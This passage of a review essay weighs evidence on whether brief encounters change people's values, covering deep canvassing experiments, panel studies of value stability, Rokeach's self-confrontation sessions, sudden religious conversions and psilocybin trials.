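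These results don't show that deep canvassing would fail to change votes. The canvassers in the new studies asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. This approach is closer to the version of the immigration conversation that left out the stories, and that version also had no detectable effect. Voters' party loyalty and the canvassers' reliance on arguments could each explain the results, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

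### Other trials up to 2026

A less successful test of deep canvassing was in Los Angeles County, where a community organisation wanted to reduce the number of people in jail. *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes* (Brock-Petroshius) reports that the organisation held more than 1,400 conversations in mostly white neighbourhoods, half of which explicitly addressed racism in the criminal justice system while the rest left race out. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (Brock-Petroshius and Gilens, 2025) reports that both versions increased support for reducing the jail population a week later. The effects were limited after voters had seen an opposing message, and also at six months.

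The results for each version are hard to interpret. Brock-Petroshius (2024) found in an earlier conference report, *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*, that only the version without race increased support after a week. Two months later, after voters had seen a message from the sheriff's department, only the version about racism did. This reversal could reflect a real difference between the conversations, but it could also be due to chance, especially since the published article describes both versions as effective after a week.

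Kalla and Broockman also mention a deep canvassing experiment on abortion in which the stories did not persuade people. They do not know whether the method would work on a subject such as climate change, where fewer people have a personal story to tell.

In *Pounding the Pavement* (2026), Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues tested a conventional canvass in Broome County, New York, where canvassers gave voters gentle arguments for or against limits on political donations and spending. The arguments against limits may have backfired and strengthened support for them. Four to seven months later, people who had heard arguments against their own view still considered the issue more important than the placebo group did, so a doorstep conversation can have a lasting effect even when it doesn't persuade.

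Organisers sometimes report more encouraging results. In *As 2020 Elections Ramp Up, New Experiment Reveals Huge Potential*, People's Action announced a "dramatic shift" among white working-class voters in three states towards including undocumented immigrants in social programmes. Broockman and Kalla helped to design the experiment, but a press release from the group that ran the canvass is weaker evidence than a published paper.

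| Trial | Subject | Average effect of being assigned the conversation | Latest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and Kalla, Miami | Transgender people | 0.16 SD | Still present at 3 months |
| Kalla and Broockman, with stories | Immigrants | 0.08 SD | Still present at about 4.5 months |
| Kalla and Broockman, arguments only | Immigrants | 0.02 SD, not distinguishable from zero | No detectable effect at about 4.5 months |
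| Kalla and Broockman, doorstep | Transgender people | 0.08 SD | Still present at 1 month |
| Kalla and Broockman, telephone | Transgender people | 0.04 SD | Still present at 1 month |
| Brock-Petroshius and Gilens | Jail policy | Increased support at 1 week | Limited at 6 months |
| Panagopoulos and colleagues, arguments only | Campaign finance | Possible backlash | Issue still seemed more important at 4–7 months |

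Broockman and Kalla ran both of the trials that found clear persuasion after three months. They exposed the problems in LaCour's data, registered their plans and published their own data, so there is no particular reason to distrust them. Still, the one long deep canvassing trial here by other researchers found less durable effects. More independent trials would make the case much stronger.

Researchers have also begun to replace the canvasser with a chatbot. *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants* describes an experiment in which 1,108 American adults talked to an AI about either immigration or smartphones. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, tested a social media chatbot that talked with people about prejudice against transgender people. One reason to try chatbots is cost, because a campaign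 that gains one supporter from every 31 people at the door needs many canvassers, while a chatbot could hold the same number of conversations cheaply.

### Whether the conversations changed values

Most of the evidence points to a change in attitudes towards one group and policies affecting it. For example, researchers asked people whether they would mind living near undocumented immigrants, or whether the law should protect transgender people from discrimination. A person could change their answers to all these questions and still rank compassion, security and tradition in the same order.

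The script seems to rely on values that voters already have. Kalla and Broockman write that the stories were meant to bring compassion to mind. A voter who remembers a neighbour's kindness already thinks that people in trouble deserve help, and the canvasser tries to get the voter to include immigrants among those people. If the conversation works this way, it changes whom the value covers rather than how much the voter cares about it. The experiments cannot confirm this, because Kalla and Broockman did not measure what went on in voters' minds.

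The conversation about immigrants had its largest effect on a question about compassion, which Kalla and Broockman left out of their count of policies because it did not concern a specific law. This effect could reflect a deeper change. But the question was part of a set about immigrants, and the canvassers had deliberately talked about compassion, so people may have remembered the theme of the conversation without caring more about compassion in general.

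A better test would be to ask the same voters about groups the canvasser never mentioned, such as prisoners or people who sleep on the street. If compassion had become more important to them, their views of these groups should have softened too. Coppock and Green's experiments give some reason to doubt this, because opinion pieces changed views only on their own subjects. Researchers could also check whether people acted differently, for instance by voting for a candidate who wanted to help immigrants. Kalla and Broockman list effects on voting and on prejudiced behaviour among the questions their experiments left open.

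## How stable values are, and one-session attempts to change them

The doorstep experiments measured attitudes, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone's values changed. Other researchers have tried to change values directly, mostly with university students in sessions of an hour or less. Their results are easier to judge when compared with how much values change when nobody is trying to change them.

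### Ten values in a circle

Most recent work uses the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognise. The theory arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and values on opposite sides conflict. The ten fall into four groups, which form two opposing pairs.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
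|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Power (status and control over others), achievement (success by society's standards) | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure) | Conservation |
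| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

If equality, which belongs to universalism, becomes more important to the voter weighing an inheritance tax, the theory predicts that power and achievement will matter less to her. Researchers can check for this, because someone who rates every value higher has not changed her priorities.

Schwartz and his colleagues developed two questionnaires. In the first, people rate 57 terms, such as "social order", from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The second describes imaginary people, such as a woman who wants to be very successful and hopes others will notice, and respondents say how similar each one is to them. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 such portraits.

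### How far adults' values move

According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, only a handful of studies have followed the same adults' values over time, and most of them covered three years or less. In one of the longest, a German study, 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers rated ten values six times between 1999 and 2017 (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*). Their average age at the start was 28.

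The correlation between one survey and the next, three and a half years later, ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 across the four groups of values. At a correlation of 0.6, if one of two randomly chosen people cares more about conservation in the first survey, there is about a 70% chance that the same person will do so in the next. That leaves plenty of room for change, but most people seem to have wavered around a position they already held rather than drifted steadily to a new one. The typical correlation between any two of the six surveys, including pairs 18 years apart, was 0.55 to 0.58, barely lower than for neighbouring surveys. Steady drift would have made answers far apart in time much less alike.

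Some values also changed. The average rating of conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8, or about 0.4 SD, over 18 years. Openness to change dipped in the participants' thirties and then recovered. Smallenbroek and colleagues also used a representative German survey covering 26 years, in which self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age and self-enhancement became less important. They conclude that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth.

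Major life events can speed up changes in values. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, list going to university, becoming a parent, migration and war among the experiences associated with such changes. It is often hard to tell how much the event itself changed people's values, because people choose many of these experiences. In an English study that Smallenbroek and colleagues describe, researchers measured police recruits' values before training and again nine months later. The recruits mostly strengthened values they already held.

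Even years of graduate study can have modest effects. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, cite an estimate that a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences shifts moral relativism by about 0.2 SD compared with having no degree. This was the largest effect that the cited study found.

### Settled positions and lasting updates

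When a person answers a survey question differently than before, the change may be lasting or temporary. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) devised a test to distinguish the two in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They used General Social Survey data from American adults who were asked the same questions three times, two years apart.

Suppose a voter gives her view of the inheritance tax in 2010, 2012 and 2014. If she changes her view and keeps the new one, her 2012 answer should predict her 2014 answer better than her 2010 answer does. If she wavers around a settled position, the two earlier answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes, beliefs and habits. For about 40% of the questions, they found no sign of lasting change. For most of the others, the second answer predicted the third only slightly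 better than the first did.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all of them had been wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people as having changed lastingly, which is under 1% of the sample. A better estimate is about 37 people, or 1.6%, because 37 people who kept their new answer, plus half of the other 220 repeating theirs by chance, makes 147.

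Kiley and Vaisey put the rate of lasting change below 1% for most questions and at no more than 5% for any. Even doubled, these rates would be small. But each rate applies to a single question, and a 1% rate on each of 183 questions would average nearly two lasting changes per person. It is therefore quite common for people to change their views for good on some subject, even though they rarely do so on any particular one.

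A second method supported the same conclusion. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) split the data into 536 sets. Settled positions explained the answers better in 71% of the sets and lasting updates did in 16%, while the rest were unclear.

The main challenge came from Lersch (2023), which used surveys that ran for much longer. *Change in personal culture over the life course* examined 428 measures in five countries and found strong evidence that adults change persistently, although the changes were small compared with the differences between people. According to Edelmann and colleagues, Lersch's average was about 0.07 SD in ten years. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, a ten-minute conversation about immigrants moved voters by a similar amount, 0.08 SD, so a small effect from one encounter can be large compared with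 how much people ordinarily change.

Edelmann and colleagues tried to settle the argument by measuring how much people change. Across 609 questions, personal change accounted for an average of less than 10% of the lasting differences in people's answers. Their method can't distinguish many small changes from a few large ones.

The exceptions suggest what makes a change last. Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change among people under 30 on several questions, including whether most people can be trusted. They also found more of it in public habits, such as going to church, than in private opinions. Someone who starts attending a church makes friends there, which makes it easier to continue.

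### Rokeach's self-confrontation

The best-known attempt to change values in one session began at Michigan State University in 1966. The psychologist Milton Rokeach reasoned that people have thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, and that values shape attitudes. He also thought that people hold inconsistent values without noticing, and that pointing out an inconsistency could make them dissatisfied with themselves. They might then change their values to feel better.

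Students ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality and a comfortable life. They then saw how other students at the university had ranked them, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter suggested that these students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Next, the participants saw that supporters of civil rights demonstrations ranked equality much higher than opponents did, and compared this with their own rankings and views on civil rights. A control group only ranked the values.

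Rokeach retested the students after about three weeks, three to five months, and 15 to 17 months. At the last test the treated students still ranked equality and freedom higher than they had before the session, while the control group had changed little. Their behaviour also changed. Months after the session, both groups received a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, inviting them to join for a dollar. More than twice as many treated students as control students responded. Few persuasion experiments have reported an effect that lasted so long.

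Critics have doubted the explanation. McLellan, whose thesis tested the parts of the procedure separately, describes it as giving students their own rankings, their peers' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation. The peers' rankings could have led students to imitate the people they admired. The interpretation made the experimenter's preferred answer obvious, and another thesis, *Evaluation apprehension as a factor in the Rokeach Value Change Paradigm*, examined whether students changed their rankings because they worried about being judged. The letter is harder to explain this way because it came from an outside organisation and had no visible link to the experiment.

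Other researchers adapted Rokeach's procedure to help people lose weight. *Value self-confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* reports that people who had succeeded in losing weight valued wisdom more than happiness, compared with people who had failed. The researchers randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to the adapted procedure, a group discussion or no treatment. Those who went through the procedure lost more weight over two months than the other groups and kept it off for another year. Changes in how they ranked wisdom and happiness seemed to explain the loss, though each group had only about 29 people.

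*The Great American Values Test* (1984), by Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, describes how they also tested the method on television. In 1979 they broadcast a half-hour programme on the local stations of all three main American networks in one part of Washington state. People in a similar city nearby could not receive it. The presenters discussed how Americans ranked freedom, equality and a world of beauty, and invited viewers to examine their own rankings. Weeks later, people in both places received letters asking for donations to causes related to these values. Those who had watched without interruption gave more than those who had not watched.

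The donations are impressive because they cost people money and came long after the broadcast. But viewers chose whether to watch and how closely, and those who watched the whole half hour on equality may already have been more willing to give. Comparing the two areas avoids part of this problem, but with only one area in each group, any local difference could be mistaken for an effect of the programme.

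### Thirty minutes of persuading oneself

More recent experiments have mostly avoided making people feel bad about themselves. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, tried to strengthen benevolence in 142 American and Israeli students with a session of about 30 minutes.

The students read about research showing that caring for others has benefits and that people do it more often than most people think. They ticked off kind things they had done, such as giving a friend advice, and wrote about one occasion in detail. Finally, they wrote an essay to convince a panel of reviewers that helping others matters. The checklist is meant to remind students that they already act on the value, and the essay to make them produce their own arguments for it. The control group did similar exercises about whether personality can change.

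The treated students came to value benevolence more in all three experiments. In the second, they were also more willing to volunteer to help others. In the third, which had 58 students, the researchers measured values before the session and four weeks after it, and the increase was still present.

Russo and colleagues report a four-week effect of d = 0.43, but it is misleading to compare this with the smaller figures from the doorstep experiments. The statistical power they report fits a test that compares the 29 treated students' answers with their own earlier ones and divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. If answers on the two occasions correlated at 0.7, the same shift would be about 0.33 standard deviations of the answers themselves, before subtracting any change in the control group. It is also unknown how much of the initial effect lasted, because nobody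 measured these students straight after the session.

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments published between 1998 and 2019, including those by Arieli and colleagues. In one, by Maio and colleagues, 175 students ranked their values, saw a made-up ranking attributed to their peers, read a short essay praising one group of values, and wrote about why their peers might hold those values. The target values rose in importance and the opposite ones fell, as the circle predicts. In another, teenagers watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who abandons his possessions to travel, and afterwards rated universalism higher and conservation lower.

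Some experiments suggest that values are easy to disturb because people rarely have to defend them. A voter who dislikes a tax has probably heard arguments on both sides, but few people ask her why equality matters. When researchers asked students to list reasons for and against caring about others, the importance they gave to these values changed. Students who read a message attacking equality became less favourable towards it and less confident in their view. Writing down arguments about equality beforehand helped other students resist such an attack. If people have so little practice defending their values, a skilful persuader might change those values more easily in the short run than attitudes on familiar political issues.

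Only two of the 25 experiments retested people weeks or months later. One was the four-week study by Arieli and colleagues. In the other, Hirose asked participants in Japan to imagine how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. Their ratings of the values rose at once, but three months later only those for environmental protection, social justice and social order were still higher. Russo and colleagues suspect that Japanese politicians helped keep the ratings for social justice and social order high by often talking about justice and order at the time. Chance could also explain the lasting increases, since a researcher who checks many values separately can expect a few increases to appear to last.

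Nearly all the experiments in the review succeeded, although many were small. Small experiments often miss real effects, so such a high success rate suggests that some failed experiments were never published. Russo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the question of long-lasting change "unsolved".

### Short sessions that fade and short sessions that last

Research on implicit bias shows how misleading an immediate result can be. Psychologists often measure this bias by timing how quickly people pair black or white faces with pleasant or unpleasant words. Someone who is faster when white faces go with pleasant words than when black faces do has an implicit preference for white people, whatever they say they believe.

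In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (2016), Lai and colleagues tested nine brief exercises that had reduced implicit racial preferences in earlier work, in experiments with 6,321 students at 18 universities. In one exercise, participants imagined a white man attacking them and a black man rescuing them. All nine exercises worked immediately, but none had a detectable effect when the researchers tested people again several hours to several days later. Implicit preferences are not values, so a change in values might last longer. But most value researchers stopped at the first test, so they could not have detected whether the effects faded.

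In *A Brief Social-Belonging Intervention Improves Academic and Health Outcomes of Minority Students* (2011), Gregory Walton and Geoffrey Cohen studied 92 black and white first-year students at a selective American college. In a session of about an hour, some of them read accounts in which older students of all backgrounds said they had worried about fitting in at first but the worry had passed. The new students then wrote an essay about their own experience and read it to a camera, having been told that this would help future students. Over the next three years, black students who had done these exercises earned higher marks than those in the control groups, which halved the gap between black and white students. A follow-up seven to eleven years after the session found that they were also more satisfied with their lives and careers.

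Walton and Cohen think such effects last because they reinforce themselves. Suppose a black student gets a poor mark on her first essay. If she takes it as proof that people like her don't belong at the college, she may avoid the professor, get no help and do badly again, which seems to confirm her fear. If she has just read that most new students struggle, she may go to the professor for advice, get a better mark next time and have a reason to go back. After a year, the professor and her new friends sustain the improvement that the session began, and she may have forgotten the session. In the later follow-up, the benefits seemed to come largely through mentors the students had found at college.

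If this explanation is right, the exercise should fail where professors and other students don't respond well. A much larger trial supports this. In *Where and with Whom Does a Brief Social-Belonging Intervention Promote Progress in College?* (2023), Walton and colleagues tested an online version lasting under half an hour in a trial of 26,911 new students at 22 American colleges and universities. The exercise raised the share who completed their first year as full-time students, particularly in groups that usually did less well, but only where a student's group had real opportunities to belong. The gain was small, about one or two percentage points, so the dramatic result among 92 students is a poor guide to what the exercise normally does.

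The belonging exercise changed what students believed about a difficulty. They already wanted to do well at college, and nothing in the results suggests that their values changed. But the same process could sustain a change in values if it led a person to spend time with new people. Kiley and Vaisey's churchgoers are an example, and this process may help explain why some religious conversions last.

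| Session | Participants | Immediate or early result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's self-confrontation | Students | Equality and freedom ranked higher | Still higher at 15–17 months; more replies to a civil rights group |
| *The Great American Values Test* | Television viewers in one area | Viewers' values moved towards those discussed | Uninterrupted viewers gave more money weeks later |
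| Benevolence exercises by Arieli and colleagues | 142 students in three experiments | Benevolence more important | Still more important at 4 weeks |
| Hirose's imagined feelings | Adults in Japan | Values rated higher | Only three values still higher at 3 months |
| Lai and colleagues' bias exercises | 6,321 students | All nine reduced implicit preference | No detectable effect after hours or days |
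| Walton and Cohen's belonging exercise | 92 students | Worries about belonging seemed less threatening | Better marks over 3 years; more satisfied after 7–11 years |
| Large belonging trial | 26,911 students | Not the main outcome | Slightly more students completed the first year |

### A changed value or a reminder

A session can raise someone's rating of a value without changing how much she cares about it. Russo and colleagues distinguish a value's importance from its accessibility, or how easily it comes to mind. A song may make a person think about pleasure even if pleasure ranks low among her values. If a researcher asks about her values while it plays, she will probably rate pleasure higher than usual, and she may also act on it. In one of the reviewed experiments, people's ratings of environmental protection and economic gain varied with the scenario they had just read, although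 nobody had tried to persuade them.

Ratings taken straight after a session therefore can't distinguish a changed value from a reminder. A reminder could also lower the opposite values, because thinking about one side of the circle tends to suppress the other, and it could change behaviour during the same visit. The most useful evidence comes from tests long after the session, when the reminder should have worn off.

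Bardi and Goodwin, in *Dual Route to value change*, suggest why some changes might survive this long. They think a value can change automatically, when something in a person's surroundings brings it to mind, or through deliberate thought. Automatic change normally needs repetition to last. Change through deliberate thought could last longer, because people have some choice over their values and may decide that one deserves more weight. A student who notices that she claims to love freedom but has never thought about other people's freedom might make such a decision in half an hour.

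Rokeach's results fit this idea better than any others, since the effect of a reminder would be unlikely to last more than a year. But the session and the letter from the NAACP were both largely about civil rights. Students may have become more favourable to that cause, or embarrassed about opposing it, without giving equality more weight in their views on wages or taxes. Civil rights were also constantly in the news, which would have kept the subject in students' minds. None of the 25 later experiments tested people more than three months after the attempt to change their values ended, so they can't confirm that such changes last for a year or more.

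Students' values may also be unusually easy to change, because young adults are more likely to make lasting changes on some questions. According to Russo and colleagues, most of the 25 experiments tried to strengthen self-transcendence values, such as concern for other people, which is relatively easy because society already regards these values as desirable. Getting a generous person to prize power over others would be a different task, and closer to the fear that a machine could override human values.

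Most likely, a short session usually brings an existing value to mind for a while. Rokeach's experiments make it plausible that some young people also reorder their values after one session, but the case for this relies heavily on research from half a century ago.

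## Accounts of sudden conversion, and drug trials that produce similar reports

Some people describe a far larger change of values than any Rokeach measured, and say it took only minutes. In 1842 Alphonse Ratisbonne, a 28-year-old French Jew with no religious belief, walked into a church in Rome while a friend ran an errand there. He saw a vision of the Virgin Mary and asked for a priest. He gave up his plans to marry, became a priest, and stayed in the Church until he died more than forty years later.

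The American psychologist William James discussed this case and many others in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), a series of lectures that still shapes research on the subject. He believed that most sudden conversions complete a change that began long before.

### A change already under way

In the lecture *Conversion*, James describes the mind as several groups of aims, only one of which directs a person's energy at any time. A president who goes camping forgets the worries of office and lives like a hunter. If he never went back, his friends would call him a changed man, although his taste for the woods was there all along. In a religious conversion, ideas that had been at the edge of a person's mind move to the centre and stay there, which amounts to a change in how the person ranks their values.

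The change can look sudden because much of the preparation happens outside awareness. James compares it to trying to remember a name. Trying harder only seems to make the name more stuck, but it comes to mind half an hour after the person gives up. Similarly, someone may struggle for months with guilt or a sense of failure, stop from exhaustion, and then feel the conflict resolve. James also compares the mind to a weakened building that stays up out of habit until a small shock brings it down. If the shock is a sermon, people may credit the sermon with a change that years of earlier weakening made possible.

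On this account, a persuader has little power over someone who isn't ready. James writes that a despairing person finds it absurd to be told that all is well. People can strengthen a belief they already half hold but can't create one from nothing.

In several of James's cases, the persuader was absent when the change came. Stephen Bradley, an American, heard a Methodist preach about the day of judgement in 1829 and felt nothing. He went home to bed, and about five minutes later his heart began to race and he felt overwhelmed by happiness. In *Conversion—Concluded*, James quotes a man whose minister and congregation prayed over him for about two hours, which only made him more wretched. He found peace when he said his prayers at home, but added that the experience made little immediate difference to his life.

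S. H. Hadley, a homeless alcoholic in New York, changed during a meeting where 25 or 30 people described how they had stopped drinking. He knelt to pray and, by his own account, never wanted whiskey again. But he had already sworn off drink in a saloon several days earlier, then had himself locked up to keep the promise.

Ratisbonne is a harder case for the theory. His friend had tried to convert him in two or three conversations, which Ratisbonne treated as a joke. He had some preparation, since he had agreed to wear a religious medal and the words of a prayer his friend gave him had been running through his head for days. But James admitted that hidden preparation might not easily explain this conversion. The theory is also hard to test, because anyone who sees no preparation can always suppose it was unconscious.

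Later researchers have moved further from the idea of sudden transformation. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) contrast the early studies with later work that treats conversion as a gradual, rational search in which the convert takes an active part.

### Early surveys and revival meetings

James took most of his statistics from Edwin Starbuck, who surveyed American Protestants in the 1890s. Starbuck found that conversions usually happened between the ages of 14 and 17. *Longitudinal study of religious and spiritual transformation in adolescents* (2014) cites a similar peak, at about 15 or 16. Starbuck also found that converts' period of guilt and worry was about one fifth as long as that of teenagers who had gone through ordinary adolescent turmoil, but much more intense. He concluded that conversion was a normal part of growing up, and that churches shortened the process by bringing it to a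 crisis.

If Starbuck was right, many of these teenagers would have reached a similar outlook without a crisis, only later. Researchers who surveyed teenagers three months after a revival meeting might then conclude that it had caused a large and lasting change, but five years later they might find no difference between those who had attended and those who had not.

Starbuck also reported on how long conversions lasted, using data from 100 members of evangelical churches. 93% of the women and 77% of the men said they had slipped back in some way, but most meant that their enthusiasm had gone up and down. Only six had abandoned the faith that their conversion had confirmed. This low figure means little, because people who had lost their faith entirely would probably have left the church and been missed by the survey.

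A better study of revival meetings would follow everyone who came forward to make a public decision, along with similar people who had not attended. A simple count of decisions would be misleading because, as Wimberley and colleagues (1975) argue in *Conversion in a Billy Graham Crusade*, coming forward at one of the American evangelist's mass meetings was largely a ritual for people who already belonged to churches. Someone who has gone to church every week since childhood may come forward and still attend the same church a year later, without the meeting having changed anything.

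George Coe, an early researcher, studied 77 people, including some who had hoped for a dramatic conversion but whom a revival had left unmoved. Those who had experienced a striking change were more often prone to vivid dreams, odd impulses and hallucinations on the edge of sleep. Under hypnosis they tended to accept suggestions passively, while nearly all the disappointed ones produced suggestions of their own. Coe thought he could predict a sudden conversion in anyone who was emotional, suggestible and prone to such experiences. He never tested this by choosing people in advance, and the groups were small, but his results suggest that a dramatic change may depend at least as much on the listener's temperament as on the preacher.

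James wrote that sudden converts, as a class, were indistinguishable from people who had never been converted. He also claimed that all the striking conversions he had quoted were permanent, although in the previous lecture he had said that nothing was known about Bradley's later life.

### Interviews with people who say they were transformed

Nearly a century later, the psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca looked for similar changes outside religion. According to Guilford Press's page for their book, *Quantum Change*, they asked in a local newspaper for stories of unexpected personal transformation and received many replies. Miller writes in *Featured Research* that they interviewed 55 people, on average 11 years after the experience, and meant the study only to describe what had happened to them.

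In *Quantum Change*, Miller and C'de Baca (2001) divide the experiences into two overlapping types. In the first, a person suddenly understands something and is certain it is true. In the second, the person feels that something greater than themselves is acting on them. One woman heard a voice tell her she no longer had to drink, and stopped that day. Her mother, also an alcoholic, had been through several treatment centres without success.

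According to Ilivitsky's summary in *Making Sense of Sudden Personal Transformation* (2011), 95% of the 55 people said their whole life had changed, and 96% said it had changed for the better. The experience lasted less than a day for 64%, so at least some of the others fall outside the definition of a single encounter. Just beforehand, 56% had felt distressed and nearly a third had been praying. About a third had someone guiding them through the experience, so the other cases are weaker evidence about persuasion.

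Miller and C'de Baca also asked people to rank 50 values as they stood before and after the experience. Miller's *Anatomy of a Quantum Change* (Spirituality & Health, 2012) reports that spirituality rose from the bottom third of the list to first place among men and third among women. Men came to care much less about achievement, fame, power and comfort, while women came to care less about safety, self-control and fitting in. *Life enjoys taking us by surprise* (Red Deer Advocate) lists the men's top three values as wealth, adventure and achievement before the experience, and spirituality, personal peace and family after it.

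No experiment in the previous section produced a reordering on this scale. But these people ranked their values from before and after the experience at the same interview, typically a decade later, so the "before" ranking relies on memory. Ilivitsky notes that the researchers did not report how reliable the ranking exercise was.

About ten years after the first interviews, C'de Baca and a colleague, Wilbourne, re-interviewed 30 of the 55 people. The others had died, were ill or could not be found. Of the 30, 29 (97%) said the change had continued. That is 53% of the original group, or 98% if the change also lasted for everyone who was missing. Even 53% would be remarkable if the original changes were as large as people remembered.

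The experience was often only the start of the change. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", had a powerful religious experience while captain of a ship carrying slaves. Miller notes that Newton made several more slaving voyages before he changed his life. An Oxford graduate in James's collection was converted alone in his bedroom, came home drunk the next day, and stopped drinking only after a second crisis. A researcher who followed up the day after his conversion would have recorded it as a failure.

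*Religious Conversion and Personality Change* (Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo, 1999) concludes that conversion has little effect on basic personality traits, such as how sociable or anxious a person is, but can profoundly change goals, attitudes, identity and sense of purpose. Miller and C'de Baca's interviews fit this pattern. When asked what had stayed the same, one person mentioned talking too much and having a temper, and another said he still procrastinated and took his family for granted.

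### Why the stories are weak evidence

One problem with conversion accounts is that converts may misremember what they were like before. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Conway and Ross randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course did not improve their marks. Afterwards, the students who had taken it remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made it seem that they had improved. Students on the waiting list did not show this bias. A convert has a much stronger reason to remember the old self as lost or selfish, especially after telling the story in church for years.

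People sometimes exaggerate how much they have changed, but voters who try to recall their earlier political positions tend to underestimate how far they have moved. People seem to remember as much change as they expect, and most expect their politics to be stable and a conversion to be dramatic.

A community can also teach its members what a conversion is supposed to be like. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, questioned 652 members of his London society, and every one said their deliverance from sin had been instantaneous. Methodists expected conversion to happen this way. James points out that Catholics and Episcopalians, who relied more on the sacraments, did not usually have the same crisis. The Methodists may have had different experiences, or they may have learned to describe a gradual change as a sudden one.

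Friends and relatives can partly check converts' accounts. *Personality change following religious conversion* (2011) reports on 60 Slovak converts who rated their personalities as they were after conversion and, from memory, before it. The researchers also asked close acquaintances how the converts had changed. Acquaintances have less reason to flatter the convert, but they know about the conversion and also rely on memory.

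The better method is to measure people before anyone knows who will convert. Researchers used this method to follow 181 people through a conversion. The converts prayed more and went to more services as the conversion approached, but their belief in God did not increase. Their personalities changed only slightly, and their well-being did not change. These were mostly ordinary changes of religion, so the result doesn't rule out a few dramatic ones, but it does suggest that dramatic stories are a poor guide to what usually happens.

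The stories also leave out people who had the same experience and did not change. If 10,000 people in a city have had an overwhelming experience and 100 of them feel permanently transformed, a newspaper request for stories of transformation would draw replies only from those 100. If researchers then interviewed 55 of them, all 55 would describe a lasting change, just as they would if the experience had transformed everyone who had it. Miller and C'de Baca write that mystical experiences more commonly fade within hours or days.

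The stories also cannot establish what caused the change. More than half of the 55 people were distressed just before the experience, and people at an unusually low point often improve with time. Ilivitsky cites the psychologist Roy Baumeister's suggestion that people may credit a single incident with a change that would have happened anyway. Miller said in a Medical Xpress article (2022) that psychologists had done little more on the subject in the thirty years since his study began. One reason is that researchers cannot schedule these experiences.

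### Psilocybin under controlled conditions

Researchers can schedule an experience that resembles a sudden conversion. William James noticed that a convert who saw a field of oats glowing with rainbow colours sounded like someone who had taken mescal, a hallucinogenic cactus. Volunteers given psilocybin, the active substance in "magic mushrooms", report similar experiences in the laboratory, and researchers can question them before they take it.

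The best-known trial took place at Johns Hopkins University. Griffiths, Richards and colleagues (2006), in *Psilocybin can occasion mystical-type experiences*, recruited 36 healthy adults who had never taken a hallucinogen. Volunteers received a high dose of psilocybin in one session and the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin) in another. They spent about eight hours of each session on a couch, wearing an eye mask and listening to music, with two trained people nearby. An experience counted as a complete mystical one if the volunteer's questionnaire answers scored highly on several features, including a sense of unity, of sacredness and of being beyond time. On psilocybin, 22 of the 36 met this standard, compared with 4 on methylphenidate.

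Fourteen months after a one-day psilocybin session in a laboratory, 58% of participants counted it among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives, and 67% among the five most spiritually significant. Nearly two-thirds said it had increased their well-being or satisfaction with life.

But when Griffiths and colleagues compared standard questionnaires on personality, mood, quality of life and spirituality from before the trial and at 14 months, only scores on a scale of mystical experience had changed. With 36 people, the researchers would probably have missed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, but they should have easily seen a transformation of the kind described in the interviews. People can evidently regard an experience as one of the most important of their lives and still answer general questions about themselves much as they did before.

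A later analysis did find a change in personality. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011) used combined data from 52 volunteers to study openness, a trait that covers imagination, curiosity and interest in art and ideas. Openness rose after a high dose, and among the 30 people who had a complete mystical experience it was still higher more than a year later. It is unclear whether the mystical experience caused the difference, because nobody was assigned to have one, and those who did may have been more inclined to change anyway.

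The most useful comparison for durable change comes from another trial by Griffiths and colleagues (2018). They randomly assigned 75 people who were taking up meditation and other spiritual practices to either high doses of psilocybin or a dose too small to have much effect. Six months later, the high-dose groups scored higher than the low-dose group on gratitude, forgiveness, religious faith and a sense of purpose, and people who knew them also noticed more improvement. This is closer to a change of values than anything the doorstep experiments found. But everyone had two drug sessions and many meetings with the staff, so the trial tested far more than one encounter.

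In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people before and after a psychedelic ceremony. Participants moved away from the view that only physical things exist and towards the view that mind is present throughout nature, and some of this shift remained after six months. A smaller trial comparing psilocybin with an antidepressant found a similar shift. *Naturalistic psilocybin use increases mind perception but not atheist-believer status*, a survey by Nayak and colleagues, found that users became more likely to attribute consciousness to animals, plants and objects, but hardly any atheists became believers.

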